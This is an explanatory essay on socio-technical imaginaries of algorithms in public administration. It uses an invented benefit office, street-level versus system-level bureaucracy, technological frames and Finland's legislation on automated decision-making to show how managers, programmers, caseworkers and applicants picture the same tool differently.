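# Socio-technical imaginaries of algorithms in public administration, and how they differ among users

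## Public-sector algorithms and the idea of a socio-technical imaginary

A socio-technical imaginary is a group's shared vision of a desirable future tied to a technology. Institutions sustain this vision, and people act it out in public. Scholars of science and technology coined the term in 2009 for national projects such as nuclear power, and some now apply it to the software that governments use to decide on benefits, taxes, fines and visas. In this setting, an algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to turn information about a person into a decision, score or recommendation. The people who commission, build, operate or are subject to the same algorithm often picture its purpose differently.

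In an invented example, a benefit office pays income support to people with low or irregular wages, who renew their claim every month by declaring what they earned. The office installs a tool that compares each declaration with the wage records that employers send to the tax authority. If the two figures are within €50 of each other, the tool renews the payment. Otherwise, it holds the payment until a caseworker has looked at the file. The manager says the tool is there to clear a backlog and to give two people with the same income the same answer. The programmer says it is there to apply the regulation exactly as written. The caseworker says it handles the easy renewals, so that she has time for people whose lives are complicated. One applicant, a cleaner whose employer often pays late, says it is there to find reasons to stop her money.

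The four disagree about what the software is for and what a good benefit office would look like, though none of them is wrong about how the software works.

### The kinds of algorithm that governments use

Public bodies use algorithms to allocate resources, assess eligibility, detect risk and triage applications (sort them by how much attention they need), according to *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's system for triaging visa applications. The techniques vary a good deal, and the kind of objection people can raise varies with the technique.

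The renewal tool works by fixed rules. Officials and programmers write the conditions in advance, and the same inputs always give the same output. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes a real example, Dutch child benefit. A municipality registers a birth and passes the data to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit. The bank's system prepares an application, the parents check it, and the computer then usually makes the decision. In 2014 it decided 77% of cases. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the family had ties abroad and the database lacked the necessary information.

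Statistical profiling sorts people into groups by a predicted outcome. The Dutch public employment service has used a Work Profiler that estimates how likely a person is to still be unemployed after 12 months, and staff use the estimate to decide who gets face-to-face help first. In *Time to Question if We Should*, the report of a May 2020 workshop, Delobelle, Scott and colleagues distinguish statistical profiling from profiling by administrative criteria, such as age and schooling, and from profiling based on a counsellor's judgement. Unlike a fixed rule, which concerns facts about the applicant herself, a statistical profile draws on what happened to other people who resembled her, so she can dispute it even when every fact in her file is correct.

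In machine learning, a program derives patterns from past records instead of following conditions written by hand. This technique can be used for statistical profiling, so the two categories overlap. The Flemish employment service has used a machine-learning model to identify job seekers at risk of long-term unemployment. Its developers left out sensitive information such as citizenship, but language skills acted as a proxy for it, and Delobelle and colleagues report that the model was more likely to misclassify people of foreign origin as high-risk.

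Generative assistants are language models that produce text on request. A caseworker might use one to summarise a long file or draft a decision letter. These assistants are the newest kind of public-sector algorithm, and most of the systems researchers have studied closely are rule-based or statistical tools from before 2022.

Agencies can use an algorithm's output in different ways. Under full automation, the output takes effect without an official looking at the case, as it does for most Dutch child benefit. Decision support gives a score or recommendation to an official, who remains responsible. The renewal tool combines the two, deciding the matching cases by itself and passing the others to a caseworker. In practice, decision support can operate almost as full automation, as it did in a profiling system that Poland's employment service ran until 2019. Counsellors could reject the system's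 result, but Delobelle and colleagues cite research showing that they accepted it in 99.4% of cases, sometimes knowing that it was wrong.

### The 2015 definition, taken apart

Most researchers cite Sheila Jasanoff's definition of socio-technical imaginaries from *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), which she edited with Sang-Hyun Kim. She defines them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". She ties these visions to shared ideas of social life and social order that people expect advances in science and technology to bring about, and that in turn support those advances. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, in *Shaping the future* (2025), reviewed 306 articles that use the concept and found that most stay close to the original wording.

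An imaginary must be "collectively held". *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, reserves the term for visions that other people adopt and start working to make real. If only the manager hopes for an office without a backlog, her hope is a private vision. It comes closer to an imaginary when her staff, the council and neighbouring offices share it and reorganise their work around it. Besides nations, the Harvard programme lists companies, campaigning organisations and fields of expert practice such as law and engineering as groups that can hold an imaginary. The programmer may well share her picture of regulation as code with other engineers but with hardly anyone in the office.

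Bacchi (2022), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR*, argues that the word "collective" tends to make a group's beliefs look more uniform than they are, and that researchers should establish exactly which collective is doing the imagining. Her objection applies to the invented office, where anyone who wrote that "the office sees the tool as a means to fairness" would be reporting the manager's view and omitting the caseworker's.

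An imaginary is "institutionally stabilised" when it no longer depends on the enthusiasm of the people who started it. The manager's picture gains institutional support when the council budgets for the expected savings and sets a target for renewals per day. The caseworker's picture is more fragile. She expects the tool to give her time for complicated cases, but if the office abolishes her colleague's post because renewals are now automated, no institution supports that expectation. Official backing alone is not enough either. Hendriks and colleagues review a study of carbon-removal technology in Sweden, where a vision had strong support from technical experts and some policymakers but failed to catch on in the wider society.

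"Publicly performed" means that people act out the vision where others can see it. A demonstration for the council is an obvious example. A less obvious one is the caseworker telling the cleaner at the counter that "the system" has held her payment, because both then behave as though the software had made the judgement. A private remark from the caseworker to a friend at lunch would not count, even if it is what she really thinks.

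The remaining term, "desirable", raises the question of who desires the future. The cleaner does not look forward to the one that the manager describes. Jasanoff allows for this, writing in a passage quoted by the anthropology blog CASTAC (2024) that the visions may also be "of resistance against the undesirable". A group of applicants, though not one worried applicant alone, could therefore hold an imaginary of their own if they organised against the tool and demanded an office where nobody loses a payment before someone has heard their explanation.

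Under a strict reading of the definition, probably only the manager's account would count as a socio-technical imaginary in the first months after the tool arrives. This is partly because managers have readier access to budgets, targets and public platforms than caseworkers or applicants do, and partly because the definition favours views backed by those resources. This helps explain why many researchers who compare users' views use looser or rival concepts.

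### Discretion, and where it goes when software arrives

Suppose the regulation behind the renewal tool refers to "income for the month", and the cleaner's employer pays her September wages in October. Her income is steady if the office counts money when she earns it, but if it counts money when she receives it, she has nothing in September and double in October, and the tool may hold her payment. Before the tool, the caseworker settled this, perhaps by telephoning the employer, using her discretion, which is her room to judge a case within the rules.

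In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, first published in 1980, Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats, which is now their usual academic name. They are the teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public and have substantial freedom in how they do it. Lipsky argued that they make policy as well as carry it out, because what the state does for or to a person depends on their decisions and the routines they invent to cope with too much work.

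Two decades later, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described how computers change this in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, using the Dutch agency that awards student grants. At first, its officials knew many of the students and had great latitude. They might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education. In the mid-1960s the agency began to install computers, initially to store data and print decisions. But automating one step required staff to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s the officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed, although they were still formally responsible. After a new law in 1986, they were replaced by clerks who entered data from forms. Once students could enter their own data,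 the clerks began to disappear too.

Bovens and Zouridis divide this history into three types of organisation. The last row of the table applies them to the invented office.

| | Street-level bureaucracy | Screen-level bureaucracy | System-level bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Supports officials, mainly by storing data | Leads the assessment of cases | Decides cases and executes the decisions |
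| Officials' part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless the citizen objects |
| Core staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion of the executing official | Ample | Little | None |
| Monthly renewals | The caseworker reads every declaration | The caseworker enters the figures and confirms the result | The tool renews the payment and nobody opens the file |

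Discretion remains when software applies the rules. Someone still has to decide what "income for the month" means, and in the invented office the programmer decided it once for every applicant. She also chose the €50 margin, or accepted it from someone who had. When she says that the tool applies the regulation as written, she overlooks her own interpretation of it. Bovens and Zouridis describe a real case in which designers translated the rules on students' travel expenses into software and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. Disputes about software in public offices are therefore often also about whose judgement counts. The caseworker who complains that the tool is crude may be right, and she is also contesting the transfer of authority from her to the programmer.

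By 2020 the transfer had gone further. Zouridis and colleagues describe a small team of developers, housed in a separate building, who propose changes to the system at the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines. The developers have no formal power to decide, but in practice they steer much of the development. Data analysts have also gained influence by looking for patterns that mark a tax return as suspicious or a debt as worth pursuing. Ministers and senior managers keep their legal authority because they still have to approve each new application, but Zouridis and colleagues leave the question of how much they really control to further research.

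Some of this change is an improvement. Few people would want the sewing rule back, and cases like that support the manager's argument for equal treatment. The systematic review *Digital discretion* suggests that moving judgement into software can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. This is roughly how the manager and the caseworker in the example differ, with the manager stressing the first set of values and the caseworker the second.

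The three-stage account has a limited scope. It began with two Dutch cases, and Bovens and Zouridis confine it to large agencies that decide thousands of individual cases under a legal framework. They expect the change to come more easily where the law has an if/then structure than where it lists interests for an official to weigh, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. Even within large agencies, the evidence is mixed. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that staff kept some freedom of interpretation and that the computer system concealed it. Officials who can no longer change a decision can sometimes still choose how to enter the facts. Job counselling fits the scheme less neatly than student grants do. *The taming of sociodigital anticipations* (2025), a study of 23 staff of the Austrian employment service interviewed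 in 2023, uses the three types to describe counsellors who feel that they administer systems when they should be supporting clients. It leaves open whether the service has reached the system level.

### Who counts as a user, and who leaves evidence

In computing, the user is normally the person at the keyboard. Delobelle and colleagues ask whether that is too narrow for employment services, where the word might also cover the unemployed, the agency and even the state that commissions the system. A broader definition makes practical sense because citizens type in much of the data themselves in highly automated agencies, and, as Zouridis and colleagues point out, the agencies rely on them to notice and report errors. Managers, caseworkers and citizens therefore all count as users here. Developers are makers more than users, but their idea of what a system is for matters because they build it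 into the system.

Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society warns in its *Methodological Pointers* that official texts tend to favour the imaginations of elites. It recommends open-ended interviews and observation to find views that nobody has written down, and the study of controversies to reach people who are less powerful or less organised. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* describes a Finnish study of law-drafting that supports this warning, since the answers about automated administration came mainly from the authorities' perspective.

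In the invented office, the purchase contract and council minutes would preserve the manager's account and perhaps some of the programmer's. A researcher would have to observe or interview the caseworker to learn that she hoped for more time with difficult cases. The log of held payments would show how often she released one but not why, and the reasons she gave in an interview might contradict the log. The cleaner would appear in the documents as a number. If she appealed or joined others in a complaint, a public file would include her account, but applicants who appeal are unlikely to be typical of those who do not. If she stopped renewing, the office would record a closed claim, and a researcher would have to find her and ask for her account.

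## Theory: from one shared vision to several competing ones

The concept of socio-technical imaginaries began as a way to compare governments. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) studied nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. People in both countries had long linked nuclear power to their idea of the nation, but in different ways. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that could run out of control and needed "containment". The South Korean state promoted "atoms for development", an idea it imported and built into its own scientific and political practices.

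The difference appeared in law as well as in speeches. In 1972 South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, issued a new constitution to extend his rule, and one of its articles called for promoting science and technology for the sake of the national economy. In 1975 South Korea capped liability for nuclear accidents at 3 billion won, about $6.2 million. By 2001 it had raised the cap to 50 billion won, still far below the American total of $10 billion. Jasanoff and Kim argue that the two imaginaries supported very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the anti-nuclear movement.

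Park's constitution is an awkward example of a collective vision because an authoritarian president imposed it. Jasanoff and Kim point in a note to historians who found spontaneous consent from below under his regime, so the vision may well have had popular support, but the constitution alone could not prove it. Similarly, the benefit office's budget and renewal target don't show whether anyone else believes in the manager's vision.

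### From nations to organised groups

The term is slightly older than the article. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a research proposal by Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling that also covered Germany, had already defined it, and the Harvard STS Program's *NSF Summary and Proposal* dates the grant to September 2007. In the 2009 definition, quoted in Carrigan's *The voyages of concepts* (2021), an imaginary consists of collectively imagined forms of social life "reflected in the design and fulfillment of nation-specific scientific and/or technological projects". Under that wording, a municipal benefit office could hold no imaginary of its own and could at most carry out the nation's.

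The 2015 definition dropped the reference to the nation and added conditions about institutions, public performance and desirability. Under it, other organised groups could also hold socio-technical imaginaries, provided they had "communally adopted" the vision.

Later papers sometimes confuse the two versions. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) quotes the 2015 wording but credits it to the 2009 article. The error matters because it suggests that the concept covered firms and movements from the start and that Jasanoff and Kim had tested all the later conditions on nuclear power.

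In a 2017 review for the British Society for Literature and Science, Matthew Paskins noted that in practice most of the book's chapters still follow national lines and bring in other groups mainly where they meet a national imaginary. The exceptions include a chapter on a company's vision for a genetically modified crop and two on global imaginaries of security and disease. None of the chapters he describes compares people who work with the same system in the same building.

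### Origins, embedding, resistance and extension

Jasanoff's concluding chapter describes four stages in the life of an imaginary. It originates with an individual or a small group, often an elite one. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner calls this early, unsettled version a "vanguard vision". One chapter follows Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and colonial politician, whose personal vision combined mining, agriculture and buildings that kept people apart. According to the BSLS review, the chapter shows how his vision grew into a collective imaginary that gave a racist state its infrastructure in the twentieth century. A future can evidently count as "desirable" under the definition even if it appals most of the people who have to live in it.

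The vision then becomes embedded as people attach it to objects, rules and routines. In the benefit office, for instance, the training manual might start to describe a held payment as an exception. Hendriks and colleagues describe some research in which much of the embedding happened through ordinary policy work, such as consultation and regulation, and other research in which companies embedded a vision by telling a story. IBM and Cisco promoted the "smart city" with a story about cities in crisis that technology would save.

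Resistance can take the form of criticism, protest or a rival vision. Hendriks and colleagues summarise an energy dispute in which supporters of coal pictured secure domestic supplies and economic growth, while opponents offered their own vision of a fair and democratic transition to other energy sources.

Extension means that an imaginary spreads to a new place, where people usually change it. Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff studied three countries that adopted what was supposedly the same model of innovation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In Britain it became a local project at Cambridge University, meant to restore national leadership. Portugal turned it into a nationwide network for catching up with other countries, and Singapore turned it into a global alliance that would make up for its small size. The official purpose of public software could change in the same way. If a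 neighbouring town without a backlog bought the renewal tool, with the same code and the same €50 margin, its manager would need another reason for having it, and might well choose catching fraud.

The stages do not follow a strict order. A study of digital border control in Europe found that visions became stable through repeated experiments and projects, especially in laboratories, and then turned into messy and disputed infrastructure outside them. Sippel and Visser, whom Hendriks and colleagues also discuss, want researchers to examine how imaginaries end and what they leave behind. This seems particularly relevant to software, because a council can lose interest in its vision of the automated office while the tool continues to hold payments every month.

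Imaginaries do not always start with elites, either. In *Hearts and minds*, Hughes (2024) followed a campaign against fracking in Ireland between 2014 and 2017. Fracking extracts oil or gas by forcing liquid into rock, and the government and energy companies expected it to be important to the country's future. Farmers, builders, teachers, parents and small business owners organised against this vision and developed an imaginary of their own, which gained legal force when the Irish legislature banned fracking in 2017. Hughes argues that the campaign owed its success as much to emotion, including its members' attachment to their county, as to evidence.

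Benefit applicants would find it harder to do what the Irish campaigners did. The campaigners lived in the same area and could recruit their neighbours. People whose payments a tool has put on hold may never meet, and some would not want their neighbours to know they claim benefits.

### What researchers have done with the concept

The review by Hendriks and colleagues shows how researchers later used the idea. It began with the 1,823 publications indexed in Scopus or Google Scholar by 10 December 2021 that cited the 2009 article or the 2015 book. After excluding theses, book chapters, conference papers and anything not in English, the reviewers selected 177 articles that mentioned Jasanoff or the concept in the title, abstract or keywords, and 435 more that used related words such as "visions" or "expectations". They kept the half of these 612 articles that used the concept to interpret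 a case or built a further concept on it. Most of the rest mentioned it only in passing.

The remaining 306 articles came from 150 journals, 105 of which had published only one. Energy was the most common subject, with nuclear power studied more than any other source. Other groups of papers covered biomedicine, farming and food, and digital technology, particularly in schools and smart cities. The reviewers' keywords include solar, wind, blockchain and space, but not welfare, social services or public administration.

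The concept came to the study of benefit offices from research on very different things, such as nuclear power stations. A power station is large and expensive, and people who dislike it can protest outside. An applicant may not know that the renewal tool exists until it withholds her money, and she may not find out even then. Researchers who look only for the kind of public argument that surrounds a power station could conclude that nobody disagrees about the tool.

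Hendriks and colleagues found that studies tend to repeatedly identify faith in technology without explaining why it lasts. They also call for more work on method, on how imaginaries relate to neighbouring concepts, and on the media and infrastructure through which people encounter them. Few of the papers they reviewed dealt with race, gender or sexual identity. Their search ended in 2021, so the review omits everything written since language models came into wide use.

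Studies in the review that compared imaginaries at different scales found that local ones tend to stay close to everyday experience, while national ones are more abstract. If this holds inside public agencies too, a minister and a caseworker may seem to disagree more than they do, because the minister is describing the country and the caseworker is describing daily work at the counter.

### Several visions, some of them for sale

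Mager and Katzenbach (2021) made the best-known case for treating imaginaries as plural in *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology*, their introduction to a special issue. They kept the idea that imaginaries are collective and have institutional support, but described them as "multiple, contested and commodified" rather than as a single vision that a state carries out.

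Of the three words, "commodified" adds the most, because Jasanoff had already written in 2015 that several imaginaries can coexist in a society, in tension or in a productive relationship. Mager and Katzenbach argue that technology companies increasingly produce the visions of the future that used to come from states, and that they partly take over public institutions' ability to govern that future. In the benefit office, a researcher would therefore ask where the manager got her picture of a fast, even-handed office. She may have developed it over twenty years in the job or read it in the supplier's brochure. If the supplier gave the same presentation to forty councils, forty managers might describe the same future in the same words, and a researcher could mistake the effect of the presentation for a conviction the managers share.

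Barkett compares two essays from 2024, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and finds that these competitors use the same rhetorical moves to present their firms as essential to a future of advanced AI. Barkett argues that such claims have influence because of who makes them, and that the same sentences from an anonymous blogger would have no effect. This is a persuasive account of how companies produce visions, but Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of texts cannot show whether audiences accept, resist or reinterpret them. The essays are therefore weak evidence that anyone beyond the firms has adopted the vision, although they are good evidence of how the firms publicly perform it.

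### Concepts made for disagreement and everyday use

Researchers who want to compare people in the same organisation can use older concepts with fewer requirements. Orlikowski and Gash (1994), in *Technological Frames*, define a technological frame as the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people in an organisation use to understand a technology. They studied a large consulting firm that was introducing Notes, a program for sharing messages and documents. They looked at what people there thought the technology was, why they thought the firm had bought it, and how they expected to use it day to day.

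The firm's technologists thought that Notes would change how consultants worked together. Many consultants saw it as a tool for their own productivity and were reluctant to spend billable hours learning it. Orlikowski and Gash called the two groups' frames incongruent and traced difficulties with the new system to this mismatch. Frames can be congruent without being identical. A manager and a caseworker can expect different things from a tool and still work together well if their expectations are compatible.

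This concept fits much of the benefit office. The programmer assumes that a caseworker will examine every held file thoroughly, while the caseworker assumes that the tool holds only files with something wrong in them. Each expects the other to do the checking, so nobody does it. A researcher could discover this by asking both of them how the tool works, without any theory of desirable futures. The concept is less useful for the cleaner, who does not belong to the organisation. It also does little to explain why so many councils want the same kind of office.

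In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) used the early history of the bicycle to show that a technology can mean different things to different groups, which they called "interpretative flexibility". Athletic young men valued the high-wheeled bicycle for sport, while many women and older men considered it dangerous. When the air-filled tyre arrived, its supporters offered it as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists did not mind vibration and saw no use for the tyre until bicycles fitted with it started winning races. They then accepted it as a way to go faster, and the argument about it died down. Pinch and Bijker called this settling of meaning "closure".

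The bicycle case also explains how disagreement shapes a design, which frames do not. The €50 margin in the renewal tool's code, for example, would depend on which group won the argument. A benefit office that sees the tool as a way to save staff time might widen the margin so that fewer files reach a caseworker, while one that sees it as a defence against fraud might narrow it.

However, Pinch and Bijker identify the relevant groups by the meaning their members share, which favours people who have already said what a technology means to them. The political theorist Langdon Winner objected in 1993 that the approach overlooks people who are affected by a technology but have no voice in its design. The cleaner would be an example.

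Taina Bucher's concept of the algorithmic imaginary covers how people imagine, perceive and experience an algorithm, and what they do as a result, whether or not they understand the software correctly. *The algorithmic imaginary* (2017) draws on the stories of 25 Facebook users who had noticed the site's algorithm, often because it had shown them something odd or hurtful, or had apparently hidden their posts from friends. Some changed what they posted, or when, hoping the algorithm would show their posts to more people.

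The cleaner believes that the renewal tool looks for reasons to stop her money. Suppose this leads her to send payslips nobody asked for, or to turn down an extra shift because she fears an unusual month will attract attention. Her belief can then affect her income even if the tool only compares two numbers. This belief is an algorithmic imaginary in Bucher's sense. She can hold it without belonging to an organised group, wanting the future she pictures or having an institution's support.

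Two differences between Facebook and a benefit office limit the comparison. Bucher argued that users' beliefs help to shape the Facebook algorithm because it responds to what they do, but a tool with fixed rules will treat the cleaner's next declaration as it treated the last, whatever she believes, until a programmer changes the rules. People who are tired of Facebook can also leave it, which someone who needs the benefit to pay her rent can hardly do.

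Researchers have nevertheless applied the concept to public services. Morris, Thelandersson and Sandberg (2026), in *Digital Futures in an Ageing Society*, cite a study of algorithms in health care in which Schwennesen argued that algorithmic imaginaries must be constantly enacted and repaired in meetings between staff and patients. Despite the shared word "imaginary", an algorithmic imaginary can be one person's guess about why her payment is late, whereas a socio-technical imaginary is a group's vision of a good society.

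### Is one caseworker's view an imaginary?

Under the strict reading of the definition, the caseworker's hope for more time with difficult cases is not an imaginary. If a study reports "diverging imaginaries" after interviews with a dozen officials, it may therefore have shown only the unsurprising fact that colleagues disagree about a piece of software.

Carrigan takes the objection further and questions what "communal" means. Many people can come to share a view by influencing one another individually. Carrigan asks what communal adoption adds to this, and suspects that researchers call a vision communal because it has spread, then use its communal character to explain the spread. He also notes that groups contain rival visions at every level. The Labour Party has a left, a centre and a right, each with smaller groups that want different futures. On this view, there is no obvious level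 at which people share a single imaginary.

Jasanoff set strict criteria for imaginaries because, she warned in a passage that Carrigan quotes, "any and every act of projection or prediction" could otherwise count as one. Carrigan shares this worry but doubts that requiring imaginaries to be "communal" solves the problem. He also expects qualifications like this to disappear when a concept moves into a new field.

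One reply is that researchers can interview individuals without claiming that each has an imaginary of her own. They can study how people take up, change or reject a vision that institutions already support. Morris and colleagues did this in Sweden, whose government announced in 2017 that the country would be the best in the world at using digital health by 2025. In 2024, they interviewed 20 professionals who worked with older people, most of them in municipal care. The interviewees regularly dealt with failing technology but remained optimistic about it, with no notable difference between occupations or age groups. They blamed failures on the circumstances or the users, and hardly ever on the technology. They also expected problems they could not solve now to disappear in the future.

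Nurses and care managers, or people of 23 and 69, differed less than one would expect if all 20 participants had formed their opinions independently. A common source is the more likely explanation, and the national vision is a plausible candidate. The study cannot rule out other explanations, such as a general cultural faith in technology or a wish to sound modern in an interview. With only two care managers in the sample, it also could not have detected a modest difference between them and the rest.

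Other evidence suggests more division. Morris and colleagues describe British research by Hamblin and others that compared policy documents, care-sector organisations, and the managers and care workers who provide help at home. The first two were mostly optimistic. The managers and care workers, for whom new devices created extra tasks and hidden responsibilities, were more ambivalent. Care workers who describe these burdens may still want the future in the policy documents and be annoyed that it has not arrived, rather than imagining a different one.

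Groups that disagree about an algorithm can still share an imaginary, a possibility that usually gets too little attention. The manager and the caseworker in the benefit office disagree about what the tool is for and who should get the time it saves, but both assume that software should handle routine renewals. A researcher who reports only their two competing imaginaries misses the one they share. The BSLS review mentions similar controversies in the 2015 book, in which the opposing sides shared assumptions about what science and technology would do for economic development.

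Another reply treats the conditions as matters of degree. Carrigan notes that a vision can be widely shared but have little institutional support, or the reverse, and wonders whether such different things deserve the same name. Hendriks and colleagues are less concerned about this, recommending imaginaries as descriptive tools and warning against treating them as fixed entities. A researcher could then say that the caseworkers' vision is widely shared, rarely public and almost without institutional support. That is more informative than a yes or no, though it would be hard to say when a vision should no longer be called an imaginary.

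The Irish campaign is the strongest reason to keep the word "imaginary" for some dissenting groups. Its members shared a vision, worked for it in public and got it into law, which is much more than a difference of opinion. Very little in a typical interview study of officials resembles this, so for most such studies the objection holds, and "frame" or "view" would be more accurate.

*The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, a website from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes imaginaries as less explicit, less tied to one issue and less goal-directed than the "problem frames" of policy research. The manager's aim of clearing a backlog by March is explicit, tied to one issue and goal-directed, so it fits the description of a problem frame better. Hendriks and colleagues similarly distinguish expectations, which help people win money and support for a particular technology,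 from the wider visions that make those expectations attractive. In a study of German industry, companies expected new digital systems to make their processes more efficient, and this expectation rested on a broader vision of Germany's industrial future. In these terms, the manager expects the backlog to be cleared, while her imaginary, if she has one, would be her idea of how a state ought to treat its citizens.

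A researcher can apply these distinctions to a single sentence, such as the caseworker's "The tool handles the easy renewals, so that I have time for people whose lives are complicated." *Sociotechnical imaginaries and public communication* breaks such statements down into the technology, its role, the speaker's certainty, the desirability of the result, and the time and place of the future described. The caseworker's sentence has a technology, a role for it and a desirable result, but no clear future, because she is describing what the tool does now. Even a sentence with every element would show only what she imagines. A researcher would need other evidence to find out who shares that vision and what sustains it.

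Staff turnover offers a practical test of whether a view is shared. If a caseworker leaves and a successor who has never met her expresses the same view a year later, it probably belongs more to the job or the group than to the person. It could still be a frame, however. To call it an imaginary, the researcher would also have to find the wider future it serves, and people and institutions working to bring that future about.

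| Claim | What a researcher must show | What would support it for the caseworker's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | One person holds the view | She says it in an interview and means it |
| Technological frame | Members of a group share assumptions about what the tool is, why the office has it and how to use it | Other caseworkers, interviewed separately, also describe the tool as a way to sort easy cases from hard ones, and new colleagues pick this up from them |
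| Socio-technical imaginary | A group shares a vision of a desirable future that depends on the technology, institutions sustain the vision, and people act it out in public | Caseworkers campaign through their union for offices where software does the routine work and staff have time for people, and the council writes those hours into its budget and rota |

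## Policy documents and law-making: the official account of what algorithms are for

The manager is the easiest to study of the four people in the invented benefit office, because the office's paperwork records her account. Ministers and national agencies leave similar records on a larger scale. They publish strategies, draft laws, speeches and answers to consultations, which researchers can read without asking for access.

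Policy and legislative documents are good evidence that a vision meets Jasanoff's criteria of public performance and institutional support, but much weaker evidence that anyone shares it. They record what an institution was willing to say in public, but they don't show whether its staff believe it or whether programmers built software that works as the minister promised.

### From a text to an imaginary

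Researchers first have to decide which documents to include. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They included any document that contained some policy measures and that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had officially labelled and published as an AI strategy. They made an exception for a 2021 announcement by the new Biden administration. The resulting 14 documents vary widely in type. The French ones are an expert report, a speech by President Emmanuel Macron and a web page, while the American ones include two defence strategies and the summary of a White House summit with industry. Some of the differences between the French and American visions may therefore come from the types of document compared.

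The next step is coding, which means asking the same questions of every text and recording the answers. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses four groups of questions to compare three manifesto-style texts about AI risks, and the questions work just as well for public software. Suppose the manager had written to the council: "After online forms, automated renewal is the next step for every benefit office. It will give all claimants a fast and equal answer and free our staff for people who need more help."

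| What the researcher asks | What the manager's two sentences contain |
|---|---|
| What does the future look like, and is the technology a solution, a threat or a help? | An office with fast and equal answers, which the tool provides |
| Who wins, who loses, and which values does the author stress? | Claimants and staff both win, nobody loses, and the values are speed and equality |
| Does the technology continue earlier progress or break with it? | It continues a line that began with online forms |
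| Is the development inevitable, or can people shape it? | It is "the next step for every benefit office", which leaves the council little to decide |

A careful coder also records omissions. The manager does not mention anyone whose payment the tool holds by mistake, or anyone who would be responsible for the mistake. A single omission is hard to interpret, since she may have been short of space, but it means more when many authors independently leave out the same thing.

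This is why researchers compare authors. Oldenburg and Papyshev took only one text from each of three camps and call the result a snapshot. A reader therefore cannot separate a camp's view from the individual author's. A consultation on a draft law is better material because many organisations answer the same questions at the same time.

### Finland's law on automated decisions

Finnish authorities began automating decisions before the country had general legislation on the practice. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), authorities "across the board" were using or planning automated procedures because they had to do more with less money. The Tax Administration and Kela, the national social insurance institution, already made automated decisions. But Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee and the country's highest overseers of legality found that procedures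 in use for several years had no legal basis. These findings and the European Union's data protection regulation led the government to draft general legislation on automated decision-making.

The University of Helsinki reports that Terhi Esko and Riikka Koulu went through all the statements produced during the drafting process to see how their writers pictured automated administration and whether the statements included the citizen's point of view. *Imaginaries of better administration* (Esko and Koulu, 2023) identifies four imaginaries: understandable, self-monitoring, adaptive and responsible administration. Esko and Koulu use the term in the sense of science and technology studies and apply it to visions within one law-making process, a much smaller setting than a national nuclear programme.

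All four names describe the administration rather than the person who receives its decisions. They are also too general to apply to the renewal tool without more detail. An explanation of the tool could be understandable to an auditor but useless to the cleaner. An office could monitor its own error rate and still not notice that one employer's late wages cause most of the held payments. Adapting the tool might mean correcting the €50 margin or changing it to save money. An office could call itself responsible without saying who covers the cleaner's rent when the tool is wrong.

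Esko and Koulu argue that the statements mostly reflect the authorities' own needs. The authorities wanted the new law to legitimise existing automation, and they treated the technology as unproblematic. In this sense, the vision's practical purpose was to keep the systems running. The public promises, by contrast, were quick and consistent decisions, large savings, and a public sector that could cope with an ageing population.

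Citizens had two roles that were hard to reconcile. The statements treated them mainly as the target of decisions, and their writers did not really expect citizens to understand the technology. Yet the authorities also rely on citizens to act as what the university calls quality controllers, because a wrong decision usually comes to light only when the person it affects complains. Esko asks how people can know when to complain if they do not understand how the authority reached its decision. People also tend to trust computers to be correct and objective, which may make them even less likely to complain. The task of finding an error therefore falls largely on the person with the least information about it, regardless of who is formally responsible for the decision.

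This is the study's most important result for comparing users. An agency that acts on the official account's picture of the citizen will build complaint forms and expect people to use them. If fewer people complain, a manager could take that as proof that the system works, and count the cleaner who gives up after one held payment as a satisfied user.

The reform settled whether Finnish authorities could automate decisions under general administrative law, adding several new sections to existing acts. Sweden had added a single provision to its Administrative Procedure Act allowing authorities to make decisions automatically, but according to the University of Helsinki, this approach soon proved too simple and needed repair. The Finnish reform did not settle how much should be automated. Koulu notes that Finland has had no legal policy discussion about the limits of digitalisation, and that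 hardly anyone asks what would happen if the state left some things as they are.

There was almost no criticism during the drafting. Authorities may have agreed because they shared a vision, or because they all had systems in use and needed the same legal protection. People with doubts may not have responded, since answering a consultation on administrative law takes time and expertise. AlgorithmWatch gives some independent support for the idea that the debate was narrow. It reported in 2020 that technical and legal perspectives dominated the discussion in central government, while the societal perspective remained marginal and people had to reintroduce it "time and again".

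Authors who agree on a word may also mean different things by it. Ahonen and Erkkilä's *Transparency in algorithmic decision-making* uses conceptual history, the study of how the meanings of political terms change and conflict, to examine what Finns mean by the transparency of automated decisions. This is a useful check on coding, because a coder who counts every favourable mention of transparency as the same value could report a consensus that does not exist.

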